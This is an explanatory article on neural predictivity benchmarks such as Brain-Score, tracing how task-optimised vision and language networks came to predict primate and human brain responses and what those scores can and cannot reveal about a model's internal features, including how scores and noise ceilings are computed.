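# What neural predictivity benchmarks reveal about the internal representations of AI models

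## What is a neural predictivity benchmark, and why might it tell us what an AI model represents?

A neural predictivity benchmark measures how well the activity inside an artificial neural network predicts recorded activity in a brain. Researchers give the network the same images or sentences that an animal or a person received, then check how much of the brain's response they can predict from the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. The best-known example is Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks models by neural predictivity and by how closely their behaviour matches that of primates. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced it for object recognition in *Brain-Score* (2018). The platform added language regions later, according to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026).

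Neuroscientists built these benchmarks to find good models of the brain, treating the network as a hypothesis about the brain. Someone who wants to know what is inside an AI model can use the same comparison in reverse, treating the brain as the better-known system and the model as the unknown. But a score that shows a network is an excellent model of the brain may still reveal little about the network.

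### One set of pictures, two tables of numbers

For example, in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) placed electrode arrays in two macaque monkeys, with 168 of the recording sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the late stage of the primate visual pathway that supports object recognition. The monkeys viewed 5,760 realistic computer-generated pictures of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables, each for 100 milliseconds. The objects varied a great deal in position, size and pose, and sat on randomly chosen natural backgrounds. For every site, the researchers averaged the spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons fire) between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared, giving one number per picture.

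Getting that one number requires showing the same image many times, because a neuron's response varies from one showing to the next. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, which appears to describe the same two animals, the experimenters collected 47 repeats of each image over several days. They used an eye tracker to check that the monkey kept its gaze within two degrees of a red dot, and discarded presentations with larger eye movements.

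The network consists of units, each of which takes in some numbers and puts out a single number, its activation. The units form layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Yamins and colleagues' classifier had four layers, with 1,250 units in the top one, so each of the 5,760 pictures produced a list of 1,250 activations there. The network was task-optimised, meaning they selected its design for how well it recognised objects. They selected it using pictures of different objects and categories from those in the 5,760 pictures, and used no brain data at that stage.

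The two tables have the same rows, but one has 168 columns of firing rates and the other has 1,250 columns of activations, with no indication of which columns correspond. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) explains why some fitting is almost unavoidable. A theory of vision may predict that a neuron fires more for faces without predicting how much more, nobody knows in advance which neurons those will be in a given individual, and the measurements are noisy or indirect. Researchers therefore relate the two tables with a mapping, which they fit to the brain data without changing the network.

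The usual choice is a linear mapping, a weighted sum of the units. For a site $s$ and a picture $x$, the predicted response is

$$\hat{r}_s(x) = b_s + \sum_{i=1}^{1250} w_{s,i}\, a_i(x)$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, and the weights $w_{s,i}$ and the constant $b_s$ are what the fitting has to find. Yamins and colleagues call the result a "synthetic neuron". They fitted one for each site on some of the pictures and tested it on pictures that the fitting had not touched. The top layer accounted for 48.5% of the variance in IT responses that was open to explanation after a correction for noise, about twice the figure for the best earlier models they tried.

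### Representations and features

A representation is a pattern of activity that carries information about a system's input in a form that later stages can use. In the classifier's top layer, the pattern consists of all 1,250 activations together. In IT cortex, it is the firing of a very large number of neurons, and the electrodes sample only a few of them.

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as the presence of a face. Networks mostly encode a feature across many units, rather than in a single unit whose activation rises whenever the feature is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews findings that single units tend to respond to several kinds of thing, in both artificial networks and brains. A face might correspond to a weighted combination of two hundred units, none of which tracks faces on its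 own. That combination is a direction in the space of all possible activations, so researchers often describe features as directions.

The two fields use the word "feature" differently. Neuroscientists who fit mappings call any set of predictor columns "features", so a statement that a layer's features predict IT may refer only to the 1,250 columns. Interpretability researchers usually mean something more specific, but they disagree about what. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) treats features as the basic elements of a representation, which cannot be split into simpler factors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as just a subspace of the representation, and whether that subspace means anything to a human needs separate evidence. A reader who takes the neuroscientists' "features" in the interpretability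 sense has therefore already assumed much of what the benchmark would need to show.

### What the recordings measure

"Brain response" also covers several quite different quantities.

Electrodes inside the brain pick up the spikes of neurons near the tip. A recording can isolate one neuron (single-unit) or pool a few neighbours (multi-unit). *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* calls well-isolated single neurons the gold standard, but the multi-unit arrays in its comparison allowed tests with about ten times as many images per site.

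Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It records these changes in small blocks of the brain, called voxels, two or three millimetres across, but blurs together activity over several seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic field just outside the skull. Both track brain activity at the scale of milliseconds but locate it poorly, to within centimetres for MEG.

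This coarseness limits what we can learn about individual features. A voxel or scalp sensor sums the activity of huge numbers of neurons, and a mapping may rely on properties of that sum. Ivanova and colleagues give an example from primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. Researchers can read the orientation of a pattern from fMRI there, but part of the signal they use may come from a large-scale bias in how V1 lays out the visual field, not from the small columns of cells that respond to orientation. Neurons may therefore not use the orientation information in the form that fMRI measures.

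### Why brain data look like a shortcut

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. Developers design the training process but usually do not know what mechanisms it produces. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network as three steps: break it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. For the image classifier, that would mean finding out which properties of a picture it encodes, in which layer and direction, and whether its output of "chair" depends on them.

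It is slow work, and human intuition is a poor guide. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that rely more on an elephant's skin texture than on its shape. They also mention a small network, built like a language model, that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, which researchers recognised only afterwards.

Brain recordings seem to help show what a model represents, because scientists have studied some brain areas for decades and have at least a partial idea of what their neurons respond to. If a model layer predicts activity in such an area well, the layer may represent the same features, and what we know about the area may also apply to the layer. The comparison also appears to show which layers correspond to which brain areas. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports a common pattern in which early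 layers of an image classifier better predict V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, while later layers better predict IT.

The clearest statement of this argument is Toneva and Wehbe's (2019) *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, which concerns language models. High-level meaning is hard to capture in a labelled test, but the brain of anyone reading a story processes it. Toneva and Wehbe used recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, eight with fMRI and three with MEG. They gave the same text to four language models of the day, including BERT, and fitted linear mappings from the models' layers to the recordings. They reasoned that if a layer predicts activity in a brain region, the two share information, so what is known about the region supports conclusions about the layer. Earlier experiments had found that some language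 areas respond to both disconnected words and connected text, while others respond only to connected text. A layer that predicts the second kind of area should therefore carry information about longer stretches of language.

Toneva and Wehbe also checked their method on a case where they knew the answer. The word representations of ELMo, another of the four models, and the number of letters in each word predicted an overlapping part of the MEG signal over the visual cortex, starting about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. Part of speech did the same over the left front of the head at around 200 milliseconds. They concluded that ELMo's representations contain letter count and part of speech, as they had expected. This gives the method some support, but letters are easy to count, so a direct test on ELMo would have given the answer without brain data. Brain data would be more useful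 for properties that nobody knows how to label, but this kind of check isn't possible for those properties. Researchers are still pursuing the idea. In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) derived axes from MEG recordings and used them to steer small language models.

The argument has two weak steps, the first of which is inferring a brain region's function from its activity. A region can take part in more than one process, so we can't tell from activity there which process is under way. Neuroscientists call this mistake reverse inference, and Toneva and Wehbe themselves warn against it. They restricted their conclusions to regions with a well-studied function in a similar task, or to cases where a layer and a specific, measured process explained the same part of the signal.

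The inference is also weak because IT is only partly understood. Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto (2025), in *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*, describe IT neurons as narrowly tuned to complex conjunctions of features, and add that IT is also critical for several forms of visual memory. This description is far from a list of features that one could look for in a model. Yamins and colleagues tested a hypothetical predictor that was given the correct category of every picture. It predicted IT better than chance, but significantly worse than the network did. The network therefore shares something with IT besides object category, but the score doesn't show what it is.

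Ivanova and colleagues point out that a neuroscientist who wants to run simulated experiments on an accurate stand-in for the brain need not care what the features are. Even raw pixels would do if their predictions came close enough to the limit set by noise. An interpretability researcher, however, is trying to learn what the features are. Pham, Matsui and Chikazoe (2023) argue in *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* that even a unit that modelled a neuron perfectly would be meaningless unless we knew the network's task and the brain region where the neuron sits.

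### Information, format and use

People who say that a model has "brain-like representations" may mean that it contains information from which brain responses can be predicted, that it encodes this information in the same form as the brain, or that it uses this information to produce its output. Each claim has to be tested separately against the evidence on neural predictivity, because support for one may not support the others. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) divides the question differently. It sets four tests and reserves the word "alignment" for models that pass them all, although most researchers use the word for any measured correspondence between a model and a brain.

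The claim about information is the easiest to support. IT neurons respond to what is in the picture, so the pixels already contain most of the information needed to predict their responses, and a sufficiently flexible mapping could in principle extract it. Success with such a mapping would show that the layer retains the information that the brain area does, but would show little about how the layer organises it.

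The restriction to linear mappings matters for the claim about format because a flexible mapping, as Ivanova and colleagues note, could turn the contents of an early layer into those of a late one, erasing the difference between them. A weighted sum is much less able to do this, so if it predicts the responses of a face-selective site across changes of pose and position, the network must already have done most of the difficult computation. This is only loose evidence about form, because a weighted sum can stretch some directions, shrink others and ignore many units. A layer can therefore match a brain area without containing a single unit that behaves like a neuron. Ivanova and colleagues call linear regression "a fairly arbitrary threshold" for biological plausibility, and it is no less arbitrary as a definition of "the same form".

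Showing that a model uses the information requires a different kind of experiment. The linear mapping in a neural predictivity benchmark is what interpretability researchers call a probe, a small predictor trained on a model's activations to find out what can be read from them. Probes usually predict a label, but this one predicts a firing rate or a voxel's response. Joshi and colleagues explain what a successful probe shows, using the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute refusal, since something earlier in the network could be driving both the activations and the refusal.

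In medicine, as in AI, something can predict an outcome without causing it. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. Its side effects, such as headaches, could help an algorithm predict whether a patient's symptoms will improve, but relieving the headache with a painkiller doesn't change the improvement. To test whether activations in a network cause its output, researchers have to change or remove some of them and observe what happens to the output. The result holds only for the conditions tested.

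The founding premise of Brain-Score does not address this gap. Schrimpf and colleagues proposed that the networks most functionally similar to the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. That may be true, but calculating a neural predictivity score does not alter the model's activations. Evidence about use has to come from other methods, such as ablation, in which researchers silence the parts of a model that match the brain and see what the model can no longer do.

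## How did trained networks overtake hand-built models in predicting neurons?

Long before they had trained networks, neuroscientists used hand-built models to predict how neurons respond to pictures. They chose each model's features from theory or physiology, so they could list what it represented. The trained networks that replaced these models in the 2010s predicted responses in IT cortex about twice as well, but nobody could list their features.

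### Models with known features

For V1, the standard building block is the Gabor filter, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges. Its output is large where the picture contains an edge of the right orientation, width and position. One common form is

$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\phi\right)$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are position coordinates turned to the filter's orientation, $\lambda$ is the spacing of the stripes, $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ set the size and shape of the patch, and $\phi$ shifts the stripes sideways. A V1-like model is a large bank of these filters. A V2-like model, aimed at the next stage of cortex, combines their outputs so that its units respond to conjunctions of edges.

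HMAX is meant to extend further, to IT. *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing* describes four kinds of layer. Units in the lowest (S1) are Gabor filters, each tied to one position and size. C1 units respond to the same edge over a small range of positions and sizes. Each S2 unit responds to a more complex pattern, such as part of a face, in roughly one place, and C2 units respond to that pattern anywhere in the picture and at any size. Each C unit gets this tolerance by passing on the largest response among the S units it covers, hence the "MAX". HMAX is a borderline hand-built model because its complex patterns usually come from patches of example pictures. In the standard version, though, nobody adjusts those patterns to make the model better at naming objects.

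These models predicted IT neurons poorly. On the recordings described above, Yamins and colleagues found that the V1-like model accounted for 16% of the explainable variance, the V2-like model for 26% and HMAX for 25%. HMAX did no better than the V2-like model even though it was designed for the later stages, with units that covered about as much of the picture as IT neurons do, and the researchers had trained it on the benchmark pictures to give it the best chance.

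The hand-built models were also bad at recognising objects that varied in position, size and pose. When all three were fixed, a simple classifier using the models' outputs came close to human accuracy. When objects could appear in any orientation, anywhere in the frame and at up to 2.5 times the size, classifiers using the models' outputs were all far less accurate than one using the IT recordings, and the one using HMAX was also less accurate than one using V4 recordings. This suggested that the models' poor object recognition and poor neural prediction might have the same cause.

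### Nearly six thousand candidates

To test that, Yamins and colleagues generated many networks and measured how accurately a classifier could sort the pictures using each network's outputs and how well those outputs predicted IT. The networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the picture, and had one to three layers. Each design had 57 settings, including the number of filters, the threshold at which a unit starts to respond and how it pools neighbouring responses. The filter weights were drawn at random from a range determined by the settings.

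The researchers drew 2,016 of these networks at random. They found another 2,043 by searching for networks that sorted the pictures into eight categories accurately, and 1,876 by searching for networks that predicted the IT recordings well. In each group, networks that sorted more accurately tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 for the random draws, 0.78 for the accuracy search and 0.80 for the IT search. None of the 57 settings was nearly as good a predictor of IT performance as accuracy, so the link wasn't a side effect of a simple property such as how much of the picture a unit covers.

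The search for accurate networks used no brain data, yet its best networks predicted IT as well as the networks selected for predicting IT. Selecting for IT prediction, however, did not produce networks that were as accurate at object recognition. Researchers who wanted a model of IT could apparently work on object recognition alone.

To push accuracy further, Yamins, Hong and colleagues built the four-layer network in the previous section with a procedure called hierarchical modular optimisation, which they detail in *Hierarchical Modular Optimization of Convolutional Networks Achieves Representations Similar to Macaque IT*. The training task was to name 36 everyday objects, with 125 synthetic pictures of each. The procedure first searched for small networks that did this well. A boosting algorithm then picked networks that made mistakes on different pictures and combined their outputs.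 The next round of search scored networks only on the pictures that the combination still got wrong. After three rounds, the procedure could start again with the combined output as its input.

The filters in this network were still random. The procedure chose the network's design and the statistics of the filters, but did not tune individual weights as ordinary training does. The network's features were therefore selected from random ones, although people often cite the 2014 result as evidence that networks *learn* IT-like features. Within months, the same comparisons included networks that learned their filters.

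### IT and V4, layer by layer

The finished network matched the IT recordings in recognition accuracy, even on the most variable pictures. Across this network, its intermediate versions and the published models, accuracy and IT prediction correlated at 0.87. The scores in Yamins and colleagues are medians over the IT sites and another 128 in V4:

| Model | Variance explained in IT | Variance explained in V4 |
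|---|---|---|
| V1-like | 16% | 11% |
| V2-like | 26% | 34% |
| HMAX | 25% | 24% |
| Network, layer 1 | 4% | 8% |
| Network, layer 2 | 21% | 48% |
| Network, layer 3 | 36% | 52% |
| Network, top layer | 48% | 33% |

The bottom layer predicted IT worse than Gabor filters did, so the advantage came from how later layers processed its output. Lower layers could predict an IT site only for a limited range of poses and positions. Predictions from higher layers held across larger changes in both, and some became specific to chairs or faces.

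V4 was in some ways the harder test. Its sites have little preference for one object category over another, so a network could not predict them well just by encoding categories, and Yamins and colleagues had selected the middle layers only for their contribution to the final answer. Those layers still predicted V4 much better than any hand-built model did. The researchers took this as strong evidence that V4 corresponds to an intermediate layer of a network whose top layer models IT.

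The correspondence between layers and brain areas is only a loose guide to what each layer represents. Layer 3 predicted V4 significantly better than the top or bottom layer did, but layer 2 was only four points behind. The top layer, supposedly the counterpart of IT, predicted V4 about as well as the V2-like model did. The scores show that the middle of the network has more in common with V4 than the ends do, but they don't place V4's features in a particular layer.

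Half of the explainable variance in IT was also still unexplained. Yamins and colleagues inferred that much of it may be irrelevant to recognising objects, because their fitted predictions showed which objects evoke similar responses across the IT population as a whole, nearly as accurately as noise allowed. This held when they fitted the mapping on four of the eight categories and tested it on the other four. They may be right, but they made this comparison with predictions they had already fitted to IT.

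### What other measures found

Two studies from the same year allow a check on this, because they compared networks with IT both with and without a fitted mapping.

Cadieu and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, first compared networks with IT cortex on recognition accuracy rather than on predicting neural responses. They used 1,960 pictures of 49 objects in seven categories and tested how well a classifier could sort them from either the IT recordings or a network's activations. A network has thousands of noiseless units, while the electrodes give a small, noisy sample. To make the comparison fair, the team cut each model down to 80 units, to match 80 recording sites, and added noise like that in the recordings. They also measured accuracy with increasingly complex classifiers, because a good representation should let even a simple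 classifier do well.

A later study tested the previous study's network alongside two that had learned their filters from large collections of labelled photographs. One was AlexNet, the 2012 network by Krizhevsky and colleagues that started the deep-learning boom in computer vision, and the other was its 2013 successor by Zeiler and Fergus. The successor matched the multi-unit IT recordings, while the V1-like, V2-like and HMAX models stayed near chance.

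Both photograph-trained networks also predicted individual IT sites better than the 2014 network. They did about as well as a mapping fitted to the 128 V4 sites, a useful comparison because V4 supplies IT's main input. But the networks and V4 did not predict the same sites well. Across IT sites, the scores of the two photograph-trained networks correlated at 0.96, while those of V4 and the Zeiler and Fergus network correlated at 0.48. This shows that a network and a cortical area can score similarly while accounting for different parts of the signal.

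Cadieu and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar or different. RSA needs no fitted weights. Researchers tabulate how different each system's responses are for every pair of pictures, then correlate the two tables. When a linear mapping to IT was applied first, the two photograph-trained networks matched IT to within the limit set by noise. Without the mapping, all three networks differed from IT by more than noise could explain. So a weighted sum of the networks' features could reproduce IT's pattern of similarities, which the features did not show on their own.

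In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) found something similar in people. They compared 37 model representations with human fMRI and monkey recordings for 96 pictures of isolated objects, measuring agreement by the rank correlation between the tables of differences. For human IT, they estimated that a perfect model would score between 0.26 and 0.48, given the noise. The best version of HMAX scored 0.14, and a combination of all 27 models with little or no training on labels scored 0.17. AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, rose from 0.03 in its first layer to 0.24 in its seventh.

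The hand-built models mostly lacked IT's grouping by category. In both humans and monkeys, IT responds similarly to human and animal faces, even though they look quite different, and it separates animate from inanimate things. The hand-built models grouped human faces, but these were mostly seen from the front and looked alike anyway. Category divisions accounted for 40% of the structure in human IT and less than 16% in any of the hand-built models.

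Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte tested whether the older models had the right features in the wrong proportions. They gave more weight to some representations and added new combinations of features that separated animate from inanimate things, faces from other objects, and bodies from other objects. The older models' score fell slightly, to 0.13. The same changes raised AlexNet's score from 0.24 to 0.38, well inside the range expected of a perfect model. AlexNet evidently had features that the older models lacked, though matching their proportions in IT required a further fit to the brain data.

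AlexNet's last layer, which scores a thousand categories, matched human IT about half as well as the layer before it (0.13 against 0.24), so being closer to the output did not by itself make a layer more like IT.

The title's claim about supervision went beyond the evidence. AlexNet differed from the older models in depth and amount of training data as well as in having labels, and the comparison included no deep network trained on a million unlabelled pictures. Researchers later found that networks trained without labels could also predict brain responses. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) write in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this makes the story "less clear cut".

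### Why the task seemed to explain the features

Neuroscientists had expected to work upwards, describing V1, then V2 and V4, and eventually IT. Yamins and colleagues proposed starting from the top. On their account, evolution and development selected IT for recognising objects, and V4 for supplying the input IT needs. They argued that a network built from similar layered operations and put under similar pressure would develop similar features, without anyone having to design those features or know what they are.

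Several results supported this, not just one high score. Across thousands of networks, those with higher accuracy tended to match IT better. Their middle layers also matched V4, though nobody had optimized them for that. The control with perfect category labels explained only 15% of the variance in IT. Yamins and colleagues concluded that accuracy and a layered architecture together produced the match, and that neither was sufficient alone.

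In the 2014 comparison of searches, the best networks from each search tied, but some later accounts overstate the result. Linsley and colleagues, for example, write that a network trained only to classify objects predicted neurons better than one trained directly on neural data. Both searches adjusted only the 57 settings, so the result is little evidence of what happens when researchers train every weight on brain recordings.

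If this argument is right and the task explains the features, a high score suggests that the network and IT both have the features that recognising objects requires. It doesn't identify those features. Yamins and colleagues looked for what their good models had in common. More layers helped, but many poor models had those as well. When they analysed the final network, they found that the settings that mattered most were the mean and spread of the filter weights and the way units pooled their inputs. These settings are part of the network's design, and they don't show what it encodes.

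### The same argument for language

Language research also had hand-built models. Traditional psycholinguistic models combine symbols, such as nouns and verbs, with explicit rules. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* contrasts them with language models, which have few or no rules built in. A language model learns from ordinary text to turn a sequence of words into a list of numbers, from which it predicts the next word.

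*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach from vision to many language models, using brain responses to sentences. The strongest transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, predicted nearly all the variance that the researchers estimated could be explained. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better, but accuracy on other language tasks showed no such relationship. As with object recognition, one task seemed to account for the match. Schrimpf and colleagues took the result as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

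They also reported that a model's architecture appeared to contribute substantially to the fit. An explanation based on the training task doesn't easily account for this, because a model has its architecture before any training. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* suggests instead that next-word prediction is simply a good way to discover features that are useful for language in general, so the brain could use the same features without predicting words. Confounds in the test materials can also raise predictivity scores for language.

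### When better networks stopped being better models

For several years, object recognition and IT prediction improved together. An earlier benchmarking study found a correlation of 0.92 between them across networks, though it was weaker among the most accurate ones. By 2023 the relationship had reversed. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) took 104 networks from Brain-Score, which predicts neural responses with a fitted linear mapping, and compared their IT scores with their accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs. On three separate sets of IT recordings, the most accurate networks predicted IT less well than some less accurate ones.

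A correlation often shrinks when we look only at the top of its range, but that wouldn't turn it negative, so the new pattern needed another explanation.

Linsley and colleagues looked for an exception to the trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and predicting neurons, using recordings from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but the experimenters moved each photograph around so that different parts of it fell where the recorded neurons respond, which let them map the parts that drove the neurons. They then scored 135 networks on how well they predicted the maps for pictures left out of the fitting. The networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks trained on extra data, networks trained without labels and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading pictures. All of these types showed the trade-off. A network with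 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons no better than one with 74.3%.

The maps gave a clue to the reason. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and the surroundings that go with faces. In the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted the recordings responded strongly to the background.

To test this, Linsley and colleagues retrained six networks on ImageNet with an extra penalty that pushed each network to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked as important for recognising the object. These networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network in all three sets of recordings. The six had familiar architectures, so the change in score came mainly from which parts of a picture they had learned to rely on. This is some of the better evidence that a neural predictivity score depends on a network's features, but it comes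 from 28 photographs and two animals, and from regions that the experimenters had chosen for their response to faces.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) put the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained around half the variance in IT. Yamins and colleagues' network had already explained nearly half in 2014, on recordings that Brain-Score also includes. The scoring methods differ in detail, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the highest scores that networks reached were close to the 2014 result.

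They also tested several hundred networks from a public library that spans a decade of computer vision. About 30% recognised objects as accurately as people, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Below the turning point, networks with higher accuracy and more training data matched IT better, but above it, none of the design choices the researchers examined, including size, architecture and training data, accounted for the differences.

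For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. As the networks and their training sets grew, the networks' object-recognition behaviour continued to become more like that of people, but their match to the visual areas levelled off rather than declined. A plateau is easier to explain than a decline, since the mapping, the pictures or the recordings might be unable to register further improvement. The two results may be compatible, because Linsley and colleagues mostly compared networks that other people had released, and the more accurate of those differ from older ones in many ways besides scale. Under either result, researchers can no longer assume that a more capable vision network has more brain-like features.

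Because of this decline, a network's score alone doesn't establish which features it uses. Two networks with the same score may be on opposite sides of the turning point, one too weak to have developed IT's features and the other using different ones. To find out what the strong networks were using, Linsley, Feng and Serre examined the networks directly, without neural recordings. They computed which pixels most affected each network's decision and compared the results with the parts of the image that people had marked. The best match came from a network of middling accuracy. More accurate networks relied increasingly on features such as background texture, and some vision transformers used watermarks.

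### Training on the brain itself

As recordings grew larger, researchers could also train every weight of a network on brain data instead of on a task. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained only on fMRI responses to a large set of natural scenes. In areas selective for faces, bodies, words and places, these networks predicted responses to new pictures about as well as the leading task-optimised networks. A network can therefore score highly without being trained to recognise objects.

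In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) used this method to test whether the layers of a network line up with stages of the cortex. They trained one network to predict V1 to V4 together, and another with a separate branch for each area. The branched network predicted these areas accurately without arranging its features in a hierarchy from V1 upwards. Accurate prediction therefore does not require the orderly match between layers and areas found in task-optimised networks.

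TRIBE v2, a system from March 2026 for predicting brain activity, combines the two approaches. It takes features from three existing models and trains a further network on brain recordings to turn those features into predictions. Unlike the weighted sum in the 2014 study, a trained network can build new features from the old ones, including features that combine information across the three models. A record score from such a system therefore measures the whole pipeline. Researchers could test what one of the three models contributes by removing it, retraining the rest and seeing how much the predictions worsen, but this would only measure what that model adds to the other two.

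## How is a score computed, and which differences between models can it not see?

To learn about a model's contents from its neural predictivity score, we need to know which differences between models would change the score, and that depends on how researchers calculate it. We will work through Brain-Score's benchmark for IT cortex because other studies still copy its method. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), for example, uses the same type of regression with the same setting to compare networks with V1, V2 and V4.

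### From pictures to a score

The benchmark uses recordings from 168 IT sites in two macaques, with the same kind of pictures and the same averaging of spikes as in the 2014 study. The experimenters showed each picture about 50 times. Published descriptions disagree about how many pictures there were. Schrimpf and colleagues give 2,560, as do Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, but Anand, Sen and Roy (2021), in *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping*, give 3,200 for the same number of sites. With 3,200 pictures, the calculation goes like this:

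1. Run every picture through the network and record the activations in one layer. A layer can have more than 100,000 units, so reduce them to 1,000 numbers per picture using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of units that vary most. Schrimpf and colleagues chose these sums using a separate set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs.
2. Divide the pictures into ten equal parts, or folds, with the same mix of objects in each. Fit the mapping on nine folds (2,880 pictures) and test it on the tenth (320 pictures). Repeat until every fold has served as the test.
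3. For each site, fit a linear mapping by partial least squares (PLS) regression with 25 components.
4. Predict the site's responses to the test pictures, and correlate the predictions with the recorded responses.
5. Take the median correlation over the 168 sites, then average the ten medians.
6. Divide by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach given how much the responses vary between repeats.

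PLS is a restricted form of ordinary regression. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that give the smallest squared error on the fitting pictures, and with 1,000 inputs it can fit a lot of noise. PLS finds the weighted sum of inputs that covaries most strongly with the site's response, removes what that sum accounts for, and repeats this until it has 25 sums. The prediction combines them, so it is still a weighted sum of the network's units. Schrimpf and colleagues used PLS because they found ordinary regression slow and not robust enough with so many inputs.

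As a formula, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\operatorname*{median}_{s}\ \operatorname{corr}_{x\in T_k}\big(r_s(x),\hat r_s(x)\big)$$

where $r_s(x)$ is the recorded response of site $s$ to picture $x$, $\hat r_s(x)$ is the predicted response, $T_k$ is the set of test pictures in fold $k$, and $c$ is the noise ceiling.

In an example on Brain-Score's software page, the ceiling for IT is 0.82, so a raw correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.50 / 0.82 = 0.61. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, so 0.61 corresponds to about 37% of the variance a model could explain.

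Papers differ in which of these numbers they report. Kubilius and colleagues describe the procedure without dividing by the ceiling, so they would report 0.50. In the software example, a raw value of 0.225 becomes a final score of 0.076, which matches dividing by the ceiling and then squaring, so the platform would show the same model as 0.37. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) also describes Brain-Score's measure as a squared, noise-corrected correlation. The 48.5% from Yamins and colleagues is also a share of variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.70.

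The median discards a lot of information. A model could fail completely on its 83 worst-predicted sites out of 168 without changing its median score. Two models can also reach the same median by predicting different sites well, as the 2014 comparison between V4 and a trained network suggested.

The score also depends on the order of the last two steps. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* divides the median correlation by the median ceiling, while Linsley and colleagues divide each neuron's correlation by its own ceiling and then take the median. Suppose three neurons have correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and ceilings of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. The first method gives 0.71 and the second gives 0.56.

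### How high could a perfect model score?

The ceiling is also an estimate. To get it, researchers split the repeats of each picture into two random halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across pictures. Suppose the correlation $h$ is 0.70. Each half contains half the repeats, so its average is noisier than the full average. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

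$$\text{reliability}=\frac{2h}{1+h}=\frac{1.40}{1.70}\approx 0.82$$

The reliability of the averaged responses is the share of their variance that would recur if the experimenters repeated the experiment. The highest correlation a model could reach is the square root of the reliability, about 0.91, because a perfect model's predictions contain no noise.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, cite earlier work showing that researchers often leave out the square root when estimating a noise ceiling. Schrimpf and colleagues' description of the IT benchmark gives the corrected correlation and mentions no square root. If the platform's ceiling of 0.82 is that corrected correlation, a raw correlation of 0.50 should become 0.55 instead of 0.61, and the model explains 30% of the explainable variance instead of 37%. This wouldn't change the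 models' ranking, since they all share the same ceiling, but it would change how much of IT seems left to explain.

Ceilings also vary between animals. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which does take the square root, reports median ceilings of 0.71 and 0.83 for two monkeys that saw the same pictures. Dividing by these ceilings would turn a raw correlation of 0.50 into 0.70 for the first monkey and 0.60 for the second.

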